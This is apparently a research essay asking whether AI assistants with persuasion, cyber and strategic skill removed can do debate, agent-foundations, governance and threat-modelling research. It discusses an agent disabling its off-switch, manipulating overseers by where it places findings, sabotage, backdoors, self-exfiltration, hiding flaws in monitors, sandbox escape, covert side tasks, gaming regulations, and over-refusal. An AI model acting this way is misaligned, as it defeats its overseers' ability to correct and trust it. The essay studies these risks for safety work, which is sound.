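Most research on debate doesn't require the research assistant to debate. The work includes writing the training code, running thousands of debates between other models and counting how often the judge was right. A restricted assistant could do this while a separate, more persuasive model did the arguing. It would still need to understand persuasion well enough to notice when a critic's confident quotation is invented or a judge keeps voting for the longer answer. We judge that debate research has a high tool dependence on persuasion if the assistant must argue, a low one if another model argues, and a high subject dependence in both cases.

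Debate is harder to use for checking the restricted assistant's own research. If the assistant had to defend an experiment against a much more persuasive critic, the critic might win even when the experiment was sound. A developer could instead have two copies of the persuasive model argue for and against the experiment, with the assistant supplying only the code and results. The two sides would then be equally persuasive, but they would also need to understand the work. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

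So the separate debater needs a good deal of research skill as well as persuasion skill, and removal was supposed to avoid having a model with both. But the debater would be easier to contain than a research assistant, because it needs no tools, network access or long conversations with staff. A developer could also limit it to 150 words at a time, which only the judge reads.

It is unclear how persuasive the debater has to be. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 debate programming, logic-puzzle and formal-proof problems before weaker AI judges. Adding a critic generally made the chosen answers more accurate, but selecting the critic's most persuasive arguments produced no measurable further gain. That suggests an ordinary model with a suitable prompt might be enough. But Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found in preliminary runs that critics that didn't train alongside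 the solver were no better than having no critic, or worse. The most likely explanation is that Arcadia Alignment only selected among existing answers, while DeepMind's solver kept learning and a fixed critic could not keep up. If so, a debater used for long training runs would have to keep getting more persuasive. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that cooperating agents can sometimes teach a learner better than opposed ones. Cooperation might therefore be a way around this problem if it requires less persuasion skill, but the result is so far only theoretical.

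A developer can't use debate to train an assistant whose persuasion skills are restricted without undoing the restriction. In DeepMind's experiments, one model played both solver and critic, and each vote it won trained it to persuade. Leaving out the critic wouldn't solve this, because the model trained without one learned to impersonate the judge. Any training that rewards an assistant for a judge's approval could restore some of the skill its developers removed, though a test with a fixed answer would encourage persuasion much less.

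## Conceptual theory of agents

Conceptual theorists ask what it means for an AI to have a goal, make a decision, deceive someone or accept correction. Many of them call this field agent foundations. They mostly produce definitions and arguments, and often no experiment can show whether these are right. For example, they call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and they argue about whether a capable agent could stay that way.

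The mathematics is often short. The hard part is deciding what the equations should describe, which requires working out what a clever agent would do to get its way. This agenda therefore depends more on strategic skill than interpretability or debate does.

### Whether an agent would let itself be switched off

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed addressing this with an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is.

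Suppose an agent that looks after a laboratory's computers is considering deleting some old files. It thinks the deletion has a 60 per cent chance of helping (worth 10) and a 40 per cent chance of destroying something important (worth −10). It can delete the files at once, switch itself off, or propose the deletion and wait. If it waits, a person who knows whether the files matter either lets it continue or switches it off.

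| Choice | If deleting helps (60%) | If deleting harms (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops only the harmful deletions. In general, let U be the unknown value of acting. Acting at once is then worth E[U] on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as either. So this agent has no reason to disable the switch.

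That result assumes that the person never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the agent's choice depends on how far it trusts its own decision and how far it trusts the person's. In the example, let p be the chance that deleting helps, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. Waiting is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

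and deleting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better than deleting when e < 1 − p, that is, when the person is wrong less often than the agent would be. An agent that is 60 per cent sure will wait for someone who is wrong a third of the time. An agent that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for someone who is wrong less than once in a hundred times.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a more realistic person, who makes mistakes mainly when the two options are worth nearly the same. Such mistakes do little harm, so the agent can tolerate more of them. But the agent has less reason to wait as it learns more. Yudkowsky considers this a flaw in the approach, because an agent that has already learned everything it can about what people want gains nothing by asking them.

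*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses another way the result can fail. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. Suppose the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 4. The agent could instead use the laboratory's old emails to judge whether the files matter, and would then be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Disabling the switch and reading the emails would be worth 5.5, minus a deduction for the effort involved.

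### Finding the move that the model leaves out

A restricted assistant could do all of this algebra, and a proof checker could confirm it. Noticing the emails takes a different skill, because the original equations don't include them. A theorist finds them by imagining that she is the agent and looking for a way around the switch.

The search becomes harder if the agent doesn't share the person's aims. Suppose it values only finishing its task, at 10, and expects the person to switch it off with probability q. Waiting is worth 10(1 − q) and continuing is worth 10, so it never waits. In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed changing the agent's goals so that it is indifferent to being switched off, in effect by compensating it for the lost value.

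Yudkowsky has described how several versions of this idea failed. In one, the agent behaved as if nobody would ever press the button, so it tended to redesign itself without one. In another, it behaved as if the button had a fixed chance of being pressed, say 10 per cent, whatever it did. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to having the button pressed unless the ticket wins. By its own calculation, it would then have a 90 per cent chance of winning. (Yudkowsky's own example was perpetual motion.)

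Another researcher replied to him with a design in which the agent plans using a deliberately false model of the world, where its computer ignores the stop signal. The agent then sees nothing to gain from disabling the stop button, but the researcher conceded that it also wouldn't care if the button broke. Yudkowsky doubts that such deliberate errors would last. He suspects that an AI built to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would start to act as if the answer were 4 if it were made much more intelligent.

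In this kind of research, one person proposes a design and another works out how the agent would defeat it. An assistant without strategic skill could help propose designs but would be poor at finding ways to defeat them, because that takes the same thinking as defeating a real off switch.

Work on deception and manipulation also requires knowledge of persuasion. A theorist might define manipulation as changing someone's mind by a method they would object to if they knew about it, and then test the definition on cases. In one case, an AI gives an overseer forty true and relevant findings and puts the worrying one at the end, where a tired reader will skim it. The theorist has to decide whether this is manipulation if the AI merely learned that reports in this order get approved. An AI research assistant that knows little about persuasion would probably suggest lies and threats as test cases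 and miss this one.

In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that advanced AIs will need to apply the concept of manipulation roughly as people would, including in cases people can't follow. He considers this urgent because the AIs that help with alignment research will probably be able to manipulate the researchers. An assistant too weak to manipulate anyone deliberately is less worrying. But training for approval could still teach it the trick with the forty findings, and if it doesn't understand manipulation, it can't warn anyone that it is doing this.

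Judging from the examples, conceptual theory has high tool dependence on strategic skill and almost none on cyber skill. Its subject dependence on persuasion skill is high for work on deception and low for most work on decisions.

### Whether research skill comes without skill at gaining power

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, debated whether an AI could be very good at research without being very good at gaining power. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing molecular machines.

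Yudkowsky argued that solving a hard problem means searching possible actions for ones that lead to a chosen result. A scientist does this when looking for an experiment that would separate two theories, and so does a prisoner looking for a way past the guards. A hard problem also contains many smaller ones, and training is likely to find methods that work on all of them before it finds a separate method for each. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, where "you get the blue car capability whether you like it or not". He also cited human evolution, in which outwitting other people rewarded brains that could model people. This helped make human intelligence general, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants.

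Ngo drew a different lesson from evolution, writing that "human brains are badly-optimised for tasks like scientific research" but well-optimised for seeking power. Training on science could give an AI the opposite strengths, so it might be far better than people at research before it was especially good at gaining power. He also thought that the ability to plan comes in degrees. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might interpret the results brilliantly, but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month.

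Yudkowsky conceded that, in a broad sense, an AI as good as Einstein at science is easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, but he thought that people who don't know what the two tasks have in common will overestimate the difference. He also found it plausible that a system could prove theorems at a superhuman level without pursuing goals in the world. Science seemed harder to him because people have to judge the answers, the hypotheses are about the real world, and designing an experiment is a form of planning.

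Ngo then asked whether training could get such systems to spend 99 per cent of their time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Asked whether an AI could be good only at designing such machines, without being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." Somebody would have to block the other skill deliberately, which he compared to making a driver of red cars unable to drive blue ones, and he didn't know how to do that. He expected the first workable alignment solution, if there was one, to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics. So he shares the aim of removal, but doubts that developers can achieve it and that an AI limited in this way could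 do enough.

Readers later added their own objections. One argued that human evolution is weak evidence for a shared core, because natural selection never rewarded proving theorems. Any animal that proves them must therefore be using abilities that evolved for something else, whether or not theorems require those abilities. Another disputed Yudkowsky's use of the mathematician John von Neumann as an example of a great scientist who also thought clearly about his own goals, noting that von Neumann supposedly wrecked a car about once a year.

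Later evidence is mixed. AI has proved important theorems, but both men had allowed for that. Opus 5 roughly matches Mythos 5 at research but is worse at finishing exploits, which suggests that models with similar research skill can differ a little in one dangerous skill. But exploit skill rose steeply between two models that had no practice at cyber tasks, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. Ngo thought a short attention span might limit an AI, but developers haven't kept that limit, and the assistants in recent training experiments worked for days.

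Who is right in this debate matters less for conceptual theory. If Ngo is right, an assistant could do experiments and proofs without much strategic skill, but a theorist of agents would still need to reason strategically. Carlsmith also mentions a worry, broadly endorsed by the debate's moderator, Nate Soares, that some research requires an AI to ask repeatedly what it is really trying to achieve, and that asking this may change its aims. An assistant that studies what agents want would have to ask this often.

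### Checking an argument by thinking about it

Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can check them. People can tell from a single number whether some work succeeded. In what he calls normal science, which includes most empirical alignment research, experiments or proofs help people decide who is right. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He counts the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual research because nobody could yet test it properly. He excludes relativity, which took a great deal of conceptual thinking, because people could test its predictions.

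The off-switch game involves both mathematical and conceptual claims. Anyone can check that E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U]. Whether the game resembles a real AI and its operators is a conceptual question, and Carlsmith notes that no formal method can settle whether a formalisation is adequate. He thinks people are much worse at judging conceptual claims. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have spent ten years comparing his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and "can't figure out who's right", although both men are honest. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research won't require major conceptual advances.

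The researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that these categories are a distraction, and that only the ease of verifying progress matters. He argued that some scientists can tell early on that an idea is right, from hints and how well it fits known facts, and then gather evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers, in his view, can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them gain status and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but replied that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make verification easy.

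They largely agree on which research is hard to check. But Byrnes's account implies that someone in a field may already have the right answer without others in the field being able to tell who does. A restricted assistant with the right answer would struggle to convince them, because it couldn't prove the answer by experiment and would be poor at arguing for it.

Another commenter pointed out that if an AI names something missing from a theory, a person can usually check the claim, but if it says nothing is missing, the person has nothing to check. An assistant that mentions the old emails has therefore helped, whatever its motives. An assistant that lacks the strategic skill to think of them will approve the theorem, and people won't be able to tell its approval from that of an assistant that searched thoroughly.

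### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without deliberate deception. The paper calls a task crisp if it has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it has none and experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong. One possible example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

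Training for approval makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes 20 mistakes in a set of arguments and reviewers notice 15 of them. Training then rewards the arguments that reviewers approve, and the assistant learns to avoid 10 of those 15 mistakes and to make the other 5 in a form that reviewers don't notice. It now makes only 10 mistakes, but reviewers miss all 10, compared with 5 before training.

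AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an assistant that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. Eventually some correct arguments may use concepts that no person can follow, and then reviewers couldn't find the errors in similar but incorrect arguments.

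It is also hard to check a conclusion that combines many results. Say ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten assume that the model wants what its operators want, and there is a one in ten chance that it doesn't, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, after experiments produced evidence against it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the experiment that exposes a mistaken safety assessment could be the release of a dangerous AI.

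### Whether plainer arguments are easier to check

Readers can check an argument in conceptual research only by understanding it, so delivering this research depends heavily on persuasion skill, which includes honest explanation. Removing persuasion skill would make some errors easier to catch but some correct arguments harder to follow.

Setting out an argument as a plain list of definitions and steps would help most with errors that good writing hides. For example, an assistant might prove that an agent always defers to its "operator", defined as someone who never makes mistakes, and then apply the result to an ordinary member of staff. A fluent writer can keep a reader from noticing that the meaning of "operator" has changed, which is easier to notice in a list.

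It would not help with the missing emails, because an omission is just as hard to see in plain prose. It also would not remove mistakes that got through training only because no reviewer understood the subject well enough to object. Finding these problems requires a reader who can anticipate what the agent would do, and a second restricted assistant would be poorly suited to that.

Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness helped AI judges in debates but misled them when they had a single adviser. A theorist reading one assistant's argument is like a judge with a single adviser, so she is probably safer with a less persuasive assistant, at least when the conclusion is that a design is safe. Failing to follow a correct argument for safety usually leads to delay.

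With warnings, the greater risk is that the assistant fails to persuade. Suppose it finds that an agent would become less willing to wait for its operators as it learned more about them. This is surprising, because learning more about what people want sounds like an improvement, and a reader who can't follow the argument may approve the design. The assistant could make up for some of its lack of persuasive skill by listing the moves it has allowed the agent and working through a numerical example, as in the table above. Colleagues could check both even if they didn't find the assistant convincing.

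Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could measure both effects. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could run it with a more persuasive writer and with a less persuasive one, and include some papers whose conclusions are surprising but correct. They would count how many errors the readers missed and how many of the correct papers the readers rejected.

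## Governance research

Governance researchers work out what rules AI developers should follow and how to check whether they do. Like theorists of agents, they have to consider how an opponent would get around a safeguard, but their opponents are existing companies and governments with skilled lawyers.

Some of the agenda's tasks need none of the three skills, and others consist of little else. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

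| Task | Persuasion | Cyber | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and compare laws | None | None | None |
| Forecast events | None | None | Low, as a subject |
| Design ways to verify an agreement | Low | Medium, mostly finding flaws | High |
| Predict how companies and states respond to a rule | Medium, as a subject | Low | High |
| Draft proposals | Medium, to explain them | None | Medium |
| Convince decision-makers | High | None | High |

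Governance research varies widely in how much strategic skill and persuasion it requires. Comparing fifty existing laws takes only careful reading, because studying a law doesn't change it. Designing a new rule takes strategic skill, because the people under it will change what they do and its author has to anticipate how. A treaty also takes persuasion, because it does nothing until governments sign it.

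### Reading laws and writing briefs

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months on each annual comparison of the fifty states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on this comparison. STARA, a tool that some of them had helped to build, got 83 per cent right. LexisNexis's commercial tool got 64 per cent and Westlaw's got 58. Answering "yes" every time would have got 50. Many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be omissions by the lawyers, and correcting for these raised its score to 92 per cent. Afane and colleagues didn't recheck the commercial tools' answers, so those scores might also have been too low.

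Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, had GPT-4o fill in an international survey on 845 science and technology policies in six countries, for about €447. They report 84 to 95 per cent agreement with human experts on the survey's fixed categories. But they counted a policy as a match if the model's and the expert's answers shared even one category, and the model selected nearly twice as many types of policy instrument as the experts. When the survey asked for a policy's objectives in free text, the model's answer had nothing in common with the expert's in about 36 per cent of cases. The model tended to describe how a government would carry out the policy, while the experts described what it was for.

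*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about summarising public opinion. The workflow it evaluated recovered many of the main themes in expert reports and worked faster, but still needed human judgement. None of these studies measures persuasion, cyber or strategic skill, and a restricted assistant could probably do the same work about as well.

### Forecasting

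AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That lead could easily be luck, and it was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

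These contests don't directly measure any of the three skills. Understanding strategy may help with a question about a war, but not with one about next month's unemployment rate.

Governance researchers often need forecasts that are harder to make than those in ForecastBench. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. A question such as "What would chip makers do if this treaty took effect?" usually has no market price to start from, and if the treaty never takes effect, nobody finds out which forecast was right.

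### A treaty limiting large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them limit the size of training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

The time a cheat needs to reach a limit of C operations with n hidden chips is

T = C / (n × r)

where r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second. Assume that r is 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might manage during training.

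| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Someone could therefore break the lowest limit in ten months with one container of chips, but breaking the highest within a few years would require a conspicuous site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

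A restricted assistant could do all of these calculations. It would have more trouble with monitoring sites that governments declare. Many proposals rely on tamper-proof cameras or chips that report what they are computing, and somebody has to check whether a government could forge the reports. That takes skill at finding flaws, and sometimes an exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

Predicting how a government might evade an AI treaty takes strategic skill. The government might split one training run between ten small buildings, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns may become practical as distributed training methods improve. It might describe a training run as ordinary service to customers. It might also keep chips it bought before the treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable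 owner. Each option is easy to understand once listed, but it is hard to think of them all and judge which one a particular government would choose.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could easily cause the treaty to fail. Somebody has to persuade a government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and persuade its parliament that rivals will accept the same inspections. A restricted assistant could prepare the facts, but people would have to do most of the persuading.

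### Experiments on predicting a response

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the strategic skill needed to predict evasion. The researchers took 32 real regulations and restored the loopholes that authorities had since closed. They then trained an open model with 30 billion parameters to get the best results it could under each rule, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes, and 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched a real one. Without this training, the same model found 54 per cent with the same number of attempts, so it already had most of the skill. It may also have read about some of the loopholes.

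This complicates removing a model's skill at gaming rules. A developer could leave out every exercise in gaming rules and still produce a model that is fairly good at it. Further training for good results under almost any set of rules could make the model better at gaming them.

Blocking the skill in use has a different drawback. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models gave usable advice on evading unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in only 24.6 per cent of 19,430 cases. The users in those cases wanted to break a rule, but a model that refuses such requests might also refuse to help someone drafting a treaty list ways around it.

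Simulated crises test strategic skill more broadly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intentions and then acted, sometimes not as announced. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 lost all of those games, mostly by showing restraint, but won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline, because its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat, and lost. An adviser could likewise misjudge a government that has kept a treaty for years and then sees a rival about to pull ahead.

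The models never made a concession in 329 turns, though real governments sometimes do. In Solopova, Skorik and colleagues' *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), by contrast, models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, and showed little adversarial reasoning. This study compared six models with groups of students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. With three to six options per choice, picking at random would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so much of the difference in tone probably comes from how the researchers set up the simulations.

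Playing well and predicting what people will do are also different abilities. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had groups of five AI agents negotiate a regulation, such as limits on trading by banks. They reached no agreement in 314 of 315 runs, and turning on the models' reasoning modes made no difference. When the agents kept structured notes on who had conceded what, they agreed in most runs. Real negotiations of this type in the United States reach full consensus about a third of the time. Since stronger reasoning didn't make these simulations more realistic, removing strategic skill might not make them much worse.

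Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated understanding an opponent from using that understanding. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, it described them accurately but gave way on them without getting enough in return. On average, buyers did better and sellers did worse than when neither side knew the other's priorities. So a model can have the subject knowledge without the strategic skill, which is roughly what removing that skill is meant to achieve.

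*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) is the negotiation study closest to a test of persuasion. It found that agents instructed to be more dominant won a larger share of the value in the deals they made, but it doesn't show whether such an agent could change a minister's mind.

### Whether officials would get better advice

Many AI rules would bind the companies that sell AI assistants. A ministry that asks an assistant whether to limit training runs is therefore getting advice from a product whose maker has a stake in the answer. As with Kumar and Garrabrant's audits, the ministry could more easily tell a sound case against the limit from a slanted one if the assistant were less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models made less accurate claims, which is another reason to want a less persuasive assistant.

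Advocacy is also a fairly small part of the work. A team may spend a year on the analysis behind a treaty and then present it at a few dozen meetings. People can do the presenting, and officials can ask them whom they represent and hold them responsible for what they promise. The case for removing persuasion skill therefore seems fairly strong in this agenda.

The case for removing strategic skill is much weaker, because it can make the analysis itself wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors can make 100 visits a year to 50 large data centres and 1,000 small ones, and that a visit always exposes an illegal training run. In the past, nine in ten illegal runs took place at large sites. An assistant that assumes this will continue recommends visiting all 50 large sites and 50 of the small ones, and calculates that this will catch

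0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905

or about 90 per cent of illegal runs. But governments that learn of the plan will move their illegal runs to small sites, where it catches only 5 per cent. Choosing sites at random would catch 100/1,050, or 9.5 per cent, wherever the runs took place. The random plan is nearly twice as good against a government that adapts, but it looks far worse on paper.

An adviser with strategic skill would probably conclude that visits alone can't enforce the limit. It might instead suggest tracking each chip from the factory onward, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because very few companies can make the chips. Officials would be safer getting no recommendation than trusting an adviser that promises 90 per cent.

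A simulation might expose the mistake. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), simulated companies found ways to comply with a rule on paper while keeping the profitable risk. A regulator that adapted its rules in the ordinary way reduced consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale. But somebody has to decide which tricks the simulated companies can try, so whoever builds the simulation needs the strategic skill instead. People could choose the tricks, or a separate model could list them without seeing the rest of the research. Either would slow the work, because each new draft of the treaty needs a new list.

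### Explaining and persuading

Leaving advocacy to people works only if the assistant can still explain its analysis to them, and explanation is hard to separate from persuasion. Suppose a proposed limit would cover four of the five largest training runs planned for next year. A memo writer could say that the limit "covers most of the largest runs" or that it "lets one of the five largest escape". Both statements are true, but they may leave a minister with different impressions, and a writer who includes both must still choose which to put first.

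Existing tests of policy writing don't settle where it becomes persuasion. *Sci2Pol* (2025) grades AI-written briefs on whether they capture a study's findings, avoid unsupported claims, suit policymakers and give concrete recommendations. A brief could score well on all four whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

Researchers could measure persuasion and explanation separately by having an assistant write one memo for the treaty and one against it, using the same facts. They would give each memo to a different group of officials, then test how well the officials understood the treaty and ask whether they supported it. The gap in support between the groups would measure persuasion, and the test scores would measure explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted assistant's memos leave support at 70 and 30 per cent, and that both groups answer 80 per cent of the questions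 correctly. If memos from an assistant with its persuasive skill removed left support at 53 and 47 per cent and test scores still at 80, the removal would have worked as intended. If scores fell to 55 per cent, the removal would also have weakened the assistant's explanations, and the people who had to argue for the treaty would understand it less well.

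## Threat modelling and red teaming

Threat modellers work out who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what abilities. A law that requires developers to show their models are safe is only as good as the resulting list of what the models might do. Red teamers test the defences by attacking them, with the owner's permission.

For example, a threat modeller might realise that an AI agent could hide a flaw in the program that monitors it, then talk a busy engineer into approving the change. A red teamer would try to carry out this plan. Planting a usable flaw takes cyber skill, winning the engineer's approval takes persuasion skill, and choosing the right engineer and moment takes strategic skill. The red teamer has to use all three skills, while the threat modeller has to understand them and needs strategic skill to think of the plan. Judging from examples like this one, the agenda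 has high tool and subject dependence on every skill that removal takes away.

### From a list of routes to a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish risk reports that explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does this for Mythos Preview. It covers a single threat, which is that an AI with wide access inside a powerful organisation could misuse that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The report lists six ways this could happen. The model could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular safety projects. It could leave backdoors in code for later models, or tamper with the data that will train them. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running secretly inside the company.

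Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. By August Anthropic had added two routes, interference with research at other AI developers and interference with decisions in major governments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, finds the case for stopping at eight unsatisfying because it rests on Anthropic having tried hard to think of others. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found that Anthropic, in a different part of an earlier report, had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before fully automating it.

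A restricted assistant could help with the list of routes by collecting past cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of what attackers did. Sorting such cases by route takes none of the three skills, but it can't turn up a route nobody has used yet. In a test at OpenAI in July 2026, agents got onto the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had set up the server partly so that agents wouldn't need to contact the internet directly. Foreseeing this meant recognizing that a safeguard could also be used as a way out.

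The next step is to state which abilities each route requires. Suppose a researcher asks a model to test a new monitor, and the model tries to make the monitor look better than it is. It would have to choose test cases that the monitor handles well, give a plausible reason for the choice, and keep the real reason out of its notes. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do every task on the six routes if it is unmonitored and can retry after failing, so the company's safety case depends on whether the model can do them secretly and on the first try.

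Anthropic then splits the likelihood of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(the model attempts it) × P(it succeeds, if it attempts it)

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises part of Anthropic's August argument, which is that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic is watching, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and step in. If Anthropic has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt (an invented figure), its chance of noticing at least one of sixty is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. But a model that waits for one good opportunity has a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A restricted assistant could do this arithmetic, but deciding whether a model would try sixty times or once requires thinking as the model would. Anthropic considered a model so cautious that it acts only in ways nobody would notice for months, and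 judged this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

The last step is to choose tests. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without being detected. When its written reasoning was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Anthropic admits that none of its tests directly measures the tasks on its six routes. In another test, an AI investigator tries to get a password out of the model over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model kept the password reliably. A restricted assistant could write the software for these tests and count the results, but it would be a poor investigator, so the models would look better at keeping secrets than they are.

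The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Step | A restricted assistant could | It would struggle to |
|---|---|---|
| List the routes | Gather and sort past incidents | Think of routes nobody has used |
| State the abilities needed | Match each ability to existing test scores | Judge which abilities an attacker could do without |
| Estimate likelihood | Do the calculations and check that they agree | Predict how a model would adapt to the defences |
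| Choose and run tests | Write the test software, score clear results | Play the attacker, recognise subtle deception |

Checking for consistency is surprisingly useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name, points out that cyberattacks drove many of the report's changes but have no chapter of their own. It also describes a setting that switched off the biological-weapons filters for Anthropic's outside feedback vendors for eleven months and stopped the company recording what the filters would have flagged. An assistant that compared the settings with the company's written rules might have caught this without persuasion, cyber or strategic skill.

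Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while being good at deceiving people and tampering with evidence. That risk is also a reason to want a restricted assistant for this work.

### What a clean result is worth

A red team may find nothing because the defence is good or because the team is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its sandbox has a serious hole, and its red team finds none. If the team would find such a hole nine times in ten, the chance of a hole falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the team would find it only two times in ten, the chance falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 per cent, even though the two teams could hand in identical reports.

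A red team therefore has to be about as good as the attackers it stands in for. Anthropic wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding them. If a company restricted all its own AI systems, they would be weaker attackers, but it would still need a strong red team because its defences also have to stop criminals and governments that use other developers' models. Researchers have begun to automate attacks on safeguards, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview itself to test the monitors it runs during training.

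### Finding, fixing and testing

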